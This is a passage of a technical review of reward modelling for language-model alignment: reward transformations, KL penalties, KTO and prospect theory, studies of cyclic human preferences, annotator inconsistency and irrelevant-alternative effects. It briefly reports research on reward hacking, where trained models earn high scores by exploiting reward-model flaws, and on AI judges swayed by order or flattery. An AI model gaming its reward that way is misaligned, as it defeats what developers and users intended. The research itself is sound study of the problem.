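Before GRPO became common, developers had begun to doubt that raw scores were the right thing to average. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that "Bradley-Terry rewards don't automatically correspond to utilities". In their example, one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9%. Few people would notice the difference, yet with a KL penalty of weight 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10.

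They propose training on log σ(r − r_ref) instead, where r_ref is the score of a reference response. This follows from the different goal of sampling responses in proportion to their starting probability multiplied by their chance of beating the reference. The odds in the example then rise by a factor of only 1.01. With the middle response as the reference, the transformation turns scores of 0, 1 and 3 into −1.31, −0.69 and −0.13. The even gamble between the other two now averages −0.72, slightly below the middle response.

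When the transformation is curved, a constant added to a prompt's rewards matters because it determines which part of the curve a response falls on, so the reference score has to come from the same prompt. In tests with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting model, while using the curve without the reference score made results worse.

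Later work suggests that this success had less to do with utility than with keeping training under control. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, with several versions of the same reward. Reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. A judge model compared each trained model with the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

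| Reward used in training | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid transformation of Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Estimated probability of beating a reference response | 70.8% |

The second and fourth rows are both linear rescalings. At any given moment, neither changes which gambles have the higher average reward, yet one ruined the model and the other nearly matched the best result. They differ in the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty, and Fu and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty or a ceiling on rewards helped. The best method had a smaller effect under GRPO. These results give developers good reasons to limit the size of rewards, but they provide little evidence about which gambles people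 would accept.

### The KL penalty and independence

The KL penalty conflicts with the independence axiom. For example, suppose A and B are the only two responses, and both have score r and a starting probability of one half.

- A policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of log 2, so its value is r − β log 2.
- A policy that always gives B has the same value.
- A policy that tosses a coin between them has a KL divergence of zero, so its value is r.

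The mixture scores higher than either response alone by β log 2, which is 0.069 when β = 0.1. The independence axiom would require all three to be equally good. The other axioms hold as long as the starting model can produce every response in question, because the objective gives each policy a finite number that changes continuously as policies are mixed.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Whitfill and Slocum treat it as a limit on the available policies. With a suitable penalty, the optimal policy is the one that maximises average reward among policies within a fixed distance of the starting model. On this reading, the ranking of policies is still linear and satisfies independence. Balashankar and colleagues instead argue that the penalty preserves the starting model's abilities while training adds new ones. If closeness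 to the starting model is valuable in itself, it is part of the goal, which is then not an expected utility over responses.

The first reading seems right when developers add the penalty only because they distrust the reward model far from its training data. But a developer who wants varied answers for their own sake has a preference that violates the independence axiom, at least if the outcomes are single responses.

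### Prospect theory in place of expected utility

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles. In their account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based a training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, on this theory.

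KTO needs no comparisons. Each response carries a label, desirable or undesirable. Let z be log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), which measures how much more probable training has made the response, and let z₀ be a reference point estimated from the policy's KL divergence. Training then maximises the average of

- σ(β(z − z₀)) for a desirable response
- σ(β(z₀ − z)) for an undesirable one

Here β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Optional weights can make one kind of response count for more.

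KTO matched or beat DPO in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison on school mathematics problems, it scored 53.5% against DPO's 40.0%. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line, which they call the risk-neutral version, accuracy on difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

That collapse should not be read as evidence about human attitudes to risk. The straight-line version lost only 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. A straight line also lets training gain without limit by making an undesirable response ever less probable, whereas the S-shaped curve flattens out, so examples with extreme values stop affecting the model.

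The method also keeps less of prospect theory than its name suggests. The outcomes it values are changes in log-probability, which users don't experience. By default it weighs desirable and undesirable responses equally, so it has no loss aversion. It also omits probability distortion, on the grounds that people never see a model's full distribution. The objective is therefore an average of a curved function of changes in log-probability, with a reference point that moves as the policy changes.

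In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore the distortion of probabilities. They assume that it has the same shape for model outputs as for money, because measuring it across so many possible outputs is intractable. With suitable data, their versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO learned to follow instructions from a fixed dataset about as well as the standard versions did from fresh samples. This result supports the training recipe but doesn't test whether the distortion has the same shape in both cases.

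*Humanline* also misstates what the vNM axioms require. It describes a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100, and says that someone who satisfies the axioms would want $60, its average payoff, to give it up. But utility need not be linear in money, so a cautious person who accepts $30 may satisfy all four axioms. Kahneman and Tversky reported real evidence against expected utility theory in 1979. In their study, 80% of subjects preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so independence requires the same preference in both.

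### Asking people about gambles

Experimenters could ask people the same kinds of question about language models. They would first collect enough comparisons to score three responses, then offer people a choice between two assistants. One always gives the middle response. The other gives the best response with probability q and the worst otherwise. If the scores are vNM utilities, people should be indifferent at q = 1/3 when the scores are 0, 1 and 3, and at q = 2/3 when they are 0, 2 and 3. A consistent departure from these values would show that choice noise and attitudes to risk follow different scales.

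A second question would test independence by having both assistants give the same fourth response three times in four and otherwise behave as before. Independence requires that anyone who preferred the first assistant still prefer it. Gambles that mix responses to different prompts would show whether a one-point difference in reward means the same for a spelling correction as for medical advice. The theorems about when a reward can express a goal assume answers to questions like these.

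Whitfill and Slocum mention deriving ratings from choices between lotteries as an idea for future work. Their comparisons of whole models come closest to this, but each labeller saw specific responses to three prompts and no probabilities. No known dataset records people's choices between gambles over language-model responses.

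## Whether individual people have cyclic preferences

In the running example, each of the three annotators has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when someone pools their choices. A cycle within one person's preferences would violate the transitivity axiom. Psychologists and economists have looked for such cycles since the 1950s, mostly using gambles, and still disagree about how common the cycles are.

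### Marriage partners and gambles

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory can't describe many people's preferences even approximately, because people judge by several criteria at once and this makes their choices cyclic. In his experiment, students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. According to *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018), each candidate lacked exactly one of intelligence, looks and wealth. Of 62 students, 17 made cyclic choices, all in the same direction. Random choices would have produced about as many cycles, but about half would have run in the opposite direction.

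May's students answered each question once, so a cycle could have come from a single careless answer. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, asked people the same questions many times. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. The prize appeared as a number and the chance as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in the chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning when comparing the two extremes.

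He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for this pattern. To pass, a student had to choose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and the better chance of winning in the extreme pair. Eight passed. If all 18 had chosen at random, about three (16%) would have been expected to pass. A student with a consistent ranking could also pass, for example by ranking the $4.00 gamble first and the rest from largest prize to smallest.

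The eight then compared every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six of them violated weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that their majority choices formed a cycle among some of the five gambles. The violation was significant for five of these people by Tversky's statistical test. In a second experiment, he screened 36 students and kept 15, who chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Their choices were cyclic in 30.7% of the sets of three applicants, while the expected rate under weak stochastic transitivity was 19.9%.

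These figures aren't estimates of how many people have cyclic preferences. Tversky wrote that he was asking whether reliable cycles could be produced at all, and he chose both the people and the options for that purpose. When he gave the screening questions to 36 other students, 13 passed with the original gambles, but only six passed when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning. If all the students had chosen at random, between five and six would be expected to pass.

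### How ignored differences add up

The rule behind these experiments is easy to apply to chatbot responses. Suppose an annotator cares most about accuracy but considers a one-point difference too small to matter, and picks the shorter response when the difference is that small.

| Response | Accuracy out of 10 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 100 words |
| B | 7 | 200 words |
| C | 8 | 300 words |

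A beats B, and B beats C, because in each pair the winner is shorter and the accuracy gap is only one point. But C beats A because it is two points more accurate. Decision theorists call the rule behind these choices a lexicographic semiorder. One of Tversky's participants described choosing between the gambles this way. When asked whether the rule might produce cycles, the participant did not think so but was not sure.

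Preferences can cycle even when a person ignores no information. In Tversky's more general model, a person compares two options one attribute at a time, converts each difference into an advantage for one option, and adds up each option's advantages. Suppose a lead in accuracy counts as the square of its size in points, and a lead in brevity counts as 1.5 for every 100 words. A then beats B by 1.5 to 1, and B beats C by the same margin, but C beats A by 4 to 3. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, such preferences are always transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the difference behind it. In that special case, the person would reach the same preferences by giving each option a total score and comparing the totals.

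He expected people to score options separately when they see them one at a time, and to compare them attribute by attribute when the display is organised that way. If he was right, an interface that has annotators consider accuracy, then tone, then length could encourage cycles that a display of whole responses would not.

Tversky doubted that such choices were irrational. Comparing options one attribute at a time saves effort and usually gives nearly the right answer. It fails mainly when the options form a chain of small trade-offs, as he designed his gambles to do.

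### A ranking that changes from one choice to the next

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute the inference from cyclic majorities to cyclic preferences. In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice between two of the meeting places A, B and C three times a week. Over many weeks, she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. She always wants the nearest place, but she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so her ranking is A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on the third.

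These are the three annotators' rankings, now held by one person on different days. Her preferences are transitive each time she chooses, and they look cyclic only when her choices are totaled across days.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether some mixture of rankings could have produced a person's choice rates. Just as for a group of consistent annotators, the three win probabilities must then satisfy

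P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

and the same must hold for the loop in the opposite direction. For up to five options, choice rates that satisfy these conditions for every set of three can always come from a mixture of rankings. The 2/3 cycle adds up to exactly 2, so it just passes.

Tversky's participants give different results on this test. His first participant chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70% of the time, the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one 60% of the time, and the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85% of the time. The sum, 2.15, exceeds the limit, but with only 20 choices per pair, the excess could easily be due to chance. The third participant had a sum of 2.35 for one set of three gambles. Across all sets of three, six of the eight participants exceeded a limit at least once, but only the third did so significantly, and one other was borderline.

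The researchers also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair, from three sets: Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles with prizes such as film rentals and books. Of the 54 resulting datasets, 52 were statistically consistent with a mixture of rankings, and the other two came from the same person. In a reanalysis of 107 pooled datasets from earlier experiments, including May's, four significantly violated the limits, about as many as chance alone would produce.

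Counting cycles would have led to a very different conclusion. In 20 rounds with the equal-winnings gambles, one student's choices formed cycles in 55 of 200 sets of three, slightly more than the average from coin tossing, yet the student's choice rates fitted a mixture of rankings.

The test detects reliable cycles well but often misses unreliable ones. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but chooses against each preference a quarter of the time. The true sum is 2.25, and with 20 choices per pair, a test of that one loop would detect the violation less than half the time. If the person errs a third of the time, the sum is 2 and the test could not reveal the cycle with any amount of data. The results are therefore strong evidence that reliable cycles are rare, but they don't rule out unreliable ones.

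### Cycles that come from slips

Regret theory gave economists a separate reason to expect cycles. In this theory, the value of a gamble depends on what one would miss by turning down the alternative, so the same gamble can have a different value when the alternative changes. In 1991 Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested the theory by comparing how often people produced the cycle it predicts and the reverse cycle. The predicted cycle was more common, which seemed to rule out random error as the explanation.

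But random error can favour one direction of cycle. Suppose someone always prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but slips on 20% of comparisons. The cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" needs only one slip, on the last pair, and occurs 12.8% of the time. The reverse cycle needs two slips and occurs 3.2% of the time. A population of such people would have no cyclic preferences but would produce one cycle four times as often as the other. Such errors could account for some of May's 17 students.

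Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti fitted a model of this kind in 1993 and found that they did not need cyclic preferences to explain people's choices. But Regenwetter and colleagues point out that the estimated error rates were high, in some cases above 25%.

Slips also complicate the test for mixtures of rankings. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of someone with the fixed ranking A, B, C who slips on 5% of the comparisons of A with B and of B with C, and on 25% of the comparisons of A with C. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are then 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15. This person fails the test despite having a single transitive ranking.

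Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, estimated the rate of slips for each choice from how often people reversed themselves when they saw it again. If a cycle reflects a person's real preferences rather than slips, the person should usually repeat it. Few people did, and the data were consistent with everyone being transitive. However, in an earlier experiment by Steven Humphrey, cycles persisted when people faced the same three choices a second time.

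Birnbaum (2011) replies to Regenwetter and colleagues in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. In their model, a person draws a new ranking for each choice. His model allows that a person can keep one pattern of preferences, possibly cyclic, throughout a session. The two assumptions make different predictions about combinations of answers, even when the choice rates are identical.

| Person whose choice rates form the 2/3 cycle | Share of rounds of three comparisons that contain a cycle |
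|---|---|
| Keeps one of the three rankings for the whole session | 0% |
| Draws one of the three rankings before each comparison | 33% |
| Has a fixed cycle and slips a third of the time | 33% |

Whole sets of answers can thus distinguish the first person from the others, but not the second from the third. *Risky decision making* (Birnbaum et al., 2016) reports that people's repeated choices are not independent, which is evidence against a fresh draw each time. It also reports that very few people, if any, are truly intransitive.

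*Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) provides the most direct recent estimate. In the study, 220 participants judged each choice four times. The estimated rate of transitivity violations was about 3%, based on a model with a separate error rate for each choice.

A second study of partner choice, *Transitive mate preferences* (Wang, He and He, 2021), had people choose repeatedly between potential partners and compared four transitive models of their choices with four that allow cycles. Individuals rarely showed cycles, and the best model overall was strong stochastic transitivity, the strictest of the transitive models. This is encouraging for reward models, because under that condition a single score for each option predicts which option in each pair a person will choose more often.

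### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reach a different conclusion by also looking at how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference, and fast choices are less likely to be mistakes. The researchers reanalysed two earlier experiments with gambles, calling a comparison fast if a participant's average time on it was below that participant's median.

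| Experiment | Possible cycles per participant | Share where majority choices formed a cycle | Share where they did so and every comparison was fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Stober and others, 2015 | 95 | 20.6% | 11.2% |
| Kalenscher and others, 2010 | 306 | 15.4% | 13.9% |

In the second experiment, about nine in ten cycles included no slow comparison. If slips had caused most of the cycles, nearly all of them should have included at least one.

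Their formal test is stricter. For every possible time limit, it compares how often a person chose x within the limit with how often they chose y. If they chose x at least as often as y at every limit, and more often at some, the person prefers x. A cycle counts as real only if every preference in it passes this test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that no model with transitive preferences can then explain the data, provided that the noise averages zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices, whatever form the noise otherwise takes.

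To see why timing helps, suppose one person switches between the three annotators' rankings and assigns utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to first, second and third place.

| Ranking at the moment | Choice between A and B | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | B | 1 |
| C, A, B | A | 0.5 |

This person chooses A twice as often as B, but the choices of B are faster because the preference behind them is stronger. Within a short time limit, the person chooses B more often, so the test does not show that they prefer A. Someone with truly cyclic preferences who made occasional mistakes would tend to choose A both more often and faster.

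Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found substantial numbers of cycles that pass the test in both experiments. In the most common kind, people make a series of small trade-offs and then reverse them in one large one. For example, they accept small cuts in the prize for small improvements in the chance of winning, then give up a large part of that chance for a much bigger prize. Tversky's participants showed the opposite pattern, favouring the larger prize at each small step but the better chance when comparing the two most different options. The researchers say their method settles the debate, but it does so only if the speed of a choice reflects the strength of the preference and not how easy an attribute is to read. If someone can compare printed prizes faster than probabilities, choices based on the prize will be fast even when the preference is weak.

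The percentages from the two camps also measure different things. Birnbaum's 3% is a model's estimate of how common real violations are after allowing for error, while the 11% and 14% are shares of possible cycles among gambles, before the stricter test is applied. None of these figures is an estimate for ordinary choices, let alone for choices between texts.

### Why the difference matters for reward models

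A person whose ranking of A, B and C changes can give a reward model exactly the same data as a person with truly cyclic preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 each, the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the data from either person and gives all three options equal scores.

The remedies are different, though. Adding the day of the week to the reward model's input would solve the problem in the adviser's case, since a separate set of scores fits each day's ranking. Adding context would not help with the annotator who ignores small differences in accuracy, because nothing about the situation changes between comparisons. In that case, a developer could ask for separate ratings of accuracy and length and decide how to combine them, or use a pairwise preference model that can represent the cycle.

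The effect of individual cycles on the fit also depends on how common they are. Suppose 3% of annotators always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest are evenly split on every pair. Each response then beats the next 51.5% of the time, and the best scores have an excess loss of about 0.0005 nats per comparison, compared with 0.057 for the 2/3 cycle. If 14% of annotators had the cycle, the excess loss would be about 0.01 nats. Individual cycles at these rates would barely affect the fit, even if they all ran in the same direction.

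### What annotation data can show

Measuring how often individual people have cyclic preferences among chatbot responses requires one annotator's separate choices on every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt. No public dataset seems to contain this. Annotators who rank a list, as in Ouyang and colleagues' project, cannot report a cycle. Large collections of comparisons usually pool many people's choices. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, partly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, but examined transitivity only in AI judges.

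In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) proposed using cycles to check whether an annotator is consistent, but had not yet tested the idea on data. Random answers to three forced choices are transitive 75% of the time, so a high rate of transitive answers is weak evidence of consistency by itself. Amidei also warns that a broad criterion such as overall quality can produce cycles when annotators attend to grammar in one pair and fluency in another. Amidei suggests skipping the third comparison whenever the first two imply its answer, which would save money but make cycles impossible to find.

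To measure how often individuals have cyclic preferences, researchers would need to show annotators all three pairs among A, B and C several times, mixed in with other prompts and spread over more than one day. Four rounds would be enough to distinguish most real cycles from mistakes. Someone with a real cycle who makes mistakes 10% of the time would produce the same cycle in at least three of the four rounds 70% of the time, while someone with a fixed ranking who makes mistakes 20% of the time would do so less than 1% of the time. With 100 annotators and 20 prompts each, this would take 24,000 comparisons and cost at least $24,000, at a dollar or more per comparison.

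Some of the responses should be ordinary samples from a language model, since triples built to trade accuracy against length would show only whether cycles are possible. Annotators should also be able to say that they have no preference, because forced choices between responses they cannot rank are close to random and produce cycles by chance. Recording response times would help identify rankings that change from one comparison to the next, although reading time would make the measurements noisier than they are for gambles. Memory is harder to deal with, because an annotator may well recognise a paragraph and repeat the earlier answer, whereas Tversky's participants weren't sure whether they had seen the same pair of gambles twice in a session.

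## Whether annotators' judgements depend on context

Annotators' judgements may shift with the wording of a question, the layout of a screen or the other responses shown. They may also shift for no reason, because the annotator had no view.

Survey researchers have long known about both problems. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, which suggested that they had no stable opinion. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic describe a milder case, in which people care about the subject but construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down.

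Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check their data for both problems before deciding how to combine annotators' answers. They hold that an answer without an opinion behind it carries no information about values, while a constructed preference carries some information that may not hold in another setting.

### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses out of 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, measured how similar the lists were, and paired similar prompts that the same annotator had rated. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated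 an identical prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. But the PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged three of these to be equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was meant to be worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. The three equivalent pairs are a better test, because the researchers' classification implies that in 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases the annotator rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

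| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm rating of each wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the security prompts, individual shifts nearly cancel out, so the average over many annotators is stable. One wording of the reactor prompt lowered the average by 15 points, and adding annotators would not remove that difference. One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and an annotator might reasonably think a request to maximise power output sounds less sinister than one to ignore alarms.

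PRISM has 136 inconsistent pairs. In 65 of them, the prompt and the response were the same, and in 44 of those the response also came from the same model. In the other 71, the prompt or the response differed, so the annotator may have had a good reason to give different scores. Scores for the 44 exact repeats differed by 35 points on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these repeats by likely cause.

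| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Error in rating | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

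The causes are the researchers' interpretations. They assumed that a greeting gives nobody a basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases with generic content ended up in the first row. They also selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that the sample therefore can't be used to estimate how common such answers are.

An appendix gives a much higher inconsistency rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. This count seems to match prompts but not responses, so it may include cases where annotators rightly gave different scores to a good and a bad response to the same prompt.

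Unstable ratings also don't necessarily mean unstable comparisons, because an annotator in a generous mood may score both responses higher and leave their order unchanged. Agreement between annotators limits how unstable comparisons can be. If people judge afresh each time, they agree with themselves on average at least as often as with one another. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so repeating a comparison with the same person should have changed the answer at most about 27% of the time.

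### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by how much that annotator's ratings varied within random sets of prompts. To label each prompt, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority's view of whether it scored above 50.

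Ghafouri and colleagues report in their appendix that 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them. They don't report how many labels would change if they dropped a random half of the annotators. Li and colleagues designed the dataset to draw 64% of its prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift in ratings can easily change the label.

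The measure also doesn't use repeated items, so it can count careful judgement as inconsistency. An annotator who rates a mild question about self-harm at 20 and a dangerous one at 90 would seem inconsistent, but may be judging carefully. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. They may have answered unreliably or drawn distinctions that others ignored. Discarding their ratings would make the labels stricter in either case.

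### Ratings, comparisons and presentation

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether annotators' preferences depend on the format of the question. Some annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, while others compared two responses and could call a tie. Over 500 pairs, the preferences implied by the ratings matched the comparisons 40.6% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other, but in 14.2% of all pairs the two formats favoured opposite responses.

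That is still poor agreement, since two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of wins and ties would match 33% of the time. But the study doesn't show that individuals change their minds when the format changes, because 13 people did the rating and another 13 did the comparing. People also disagreed within a format. When a fourth annotator compared two responses, their answer matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting some ties as half a match.

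In a follow-up, annotators rated both responses side by side. The preferences implied by these ratings disagreed with those from separate ratings on 58% of pairs, about as often as the direct comparisons did. Seeing the other response may matter more than whether annotators rate responses or choose between them, but it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement is noise because annotators did not repeat the task in the same format.

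The evaluation format also affected which reward model did better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They then measured how often people preferred the picks to a reference model's answers. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained reward model improved on random picks by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers separately, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the ratings-trained one 5.0.

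Length had no visible effect on which responses people preferred in this study. Preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, but Bansal and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out a general preference for longer answers.

There is little recent evidence on whether the order of two responses affects people's judgements. *FiRE* (2026), a paper on evaluating translations, tested AI judges for order effects but not its human annotators, who might have remembered a pair if they had seen it again in reverse order. Researchers could avoid this problem and still measure the average effect by showing each order to different people.

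AI judges are sensitive to how responses are presented. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the order of the two texts alone decided between 8% and 84% of their choices, with a median of 40%. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took responses that AI judges had rejected and made them more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of the judges' direct comparisons, but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. Showing two responses together can therefore draw attention to irrelevant differences, though neither study shows how strongly this affects people.

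### When another response changes the choice

The context also includes the other responses on offer. Luce's choice rule assumes that these don't affect the odds of choosing one response over another, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" with half and divide the rest between the two words for cats, but under IIA "dog" would drop to a third.

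Everyone in this example has fixed preferences. In the attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982, people's preferences seem to change. Suppose annotators split evenly between A, a detailed response, and B, a brief one. The developer then adds a third response that is as long as A but less accurate. Hardly anyone chooses it, but A's share rises to 60%, perhaps because A is now clearly better than one of the other options. No mixture of fixed rankings can explain this, because an extra option can't move anyone with a fixed ranking from B to A. Later experiments found the effect much weaker when people saw pictures of the options instead of numbers, so its strength for chatbot responses is hard to predict.

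Xu and colleagues tested how well a reward model performs when choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Their prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the annotators, and was told to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. When each choice was between one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each choice was between one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the short answers higher.

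A model that assumes IIA gives the short answer a lead of 0.25 because the short answer gets 30% of the choices, while the three informative answers split the other 70%, or about 23% each. It would give the informative answer a lead of 0.85 if it were fitted to choices between two answers.

A good starting model can make this error more likely. Suppose that it produces the more popular kind of response with probability ζ, and that annotators choose the best of k samples. Xu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with k of at least 3 and enough data, training favours the less popular kind if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is below

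(ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ)

With ζ = 0.8 and k = 4, this threshold is 66%, so a majority of 65% would lose. With k = 2, the formula gives 50% for every ζ, so the error does not arise in choices between two responses.

Breaking a choice among four answers into pairs doesn't necessarily help. If the chosen answer counts as beating each of the others, the short answer beats any given informative one in 30% of the queries and loses to it in 23%, so it still wins 56% of the recorded comparisons between the two. Asking for a complete ranking solves the problem here, because 70% of annotators would rank every informative answer above the short one.

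These effects don't show up in purely pairwise data because there is no third response to change the odds. "Dog", "cat" and "feline" each win half their comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, and the error appears only if someone uses the scores to predict choices from a longer list. Such lists occur in practice. Lambert notes that choosing from several options is the default for image models, and Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several replies to someone helping a customer.

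Even when annotators compare only two responses, each response is part of the other's context and may affect which quality they attend to. As Amidei warned, annotators can produce cycles if they change their criterion between pairs, but the data don't show what caused a cycle.

Some training methods are also sensitive to how many equivalent phrasings an idea has, even when the data are pairwise. Inclusive learning, for example, adjusts the policy so that the relative probabilities of two responses match how often people choose each. Suppose that 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 equivalent phrasings, and 40% prefer one with 100. Each phrasing of the first idea becomes 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second, so the policy expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time.

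Maura-Rivero and colleagues' colour experiment tested a different kind of IIA, which is a property of the training method rather than of the annotators.

### What context does to the fitted scores

A reward model that receives the context as input can learn separate scores for each context. Suppose annotators are in a hurry half the time. When hurried, they prefer a short response to a long one in 80% of comparisons, but when they have more time, they prefer the long one in 80%. Separate scores fit both cases exactly, with the short response scoring 1.39 higher when annotators are in a hurry and 1.39 lower when they aren't. If nobody records whether annotators were in a hurry, each response wins half the time, so the model scores them equally.

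Pooling can also produce data that no scores fit, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly in every context.

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Cycle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 90% | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| Second context | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Equal mixture | 70% | 70% | 90% | −0.50 |

Given the first two rates in the mixture, the model would predict that A beats C about 84% of the time. A researcher could easily mistake the difference for noise. Two equally common contexts of this kind can't produce a majority cycle, because A beats B overall exactly when A's scores in the two contexts add up to more than B's. Three contexts can produce one, as the adviser's choices show. Differences between annotators have the same effect when the reward model's input doesn't identify the annotator, which is one form of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call "hidden context".

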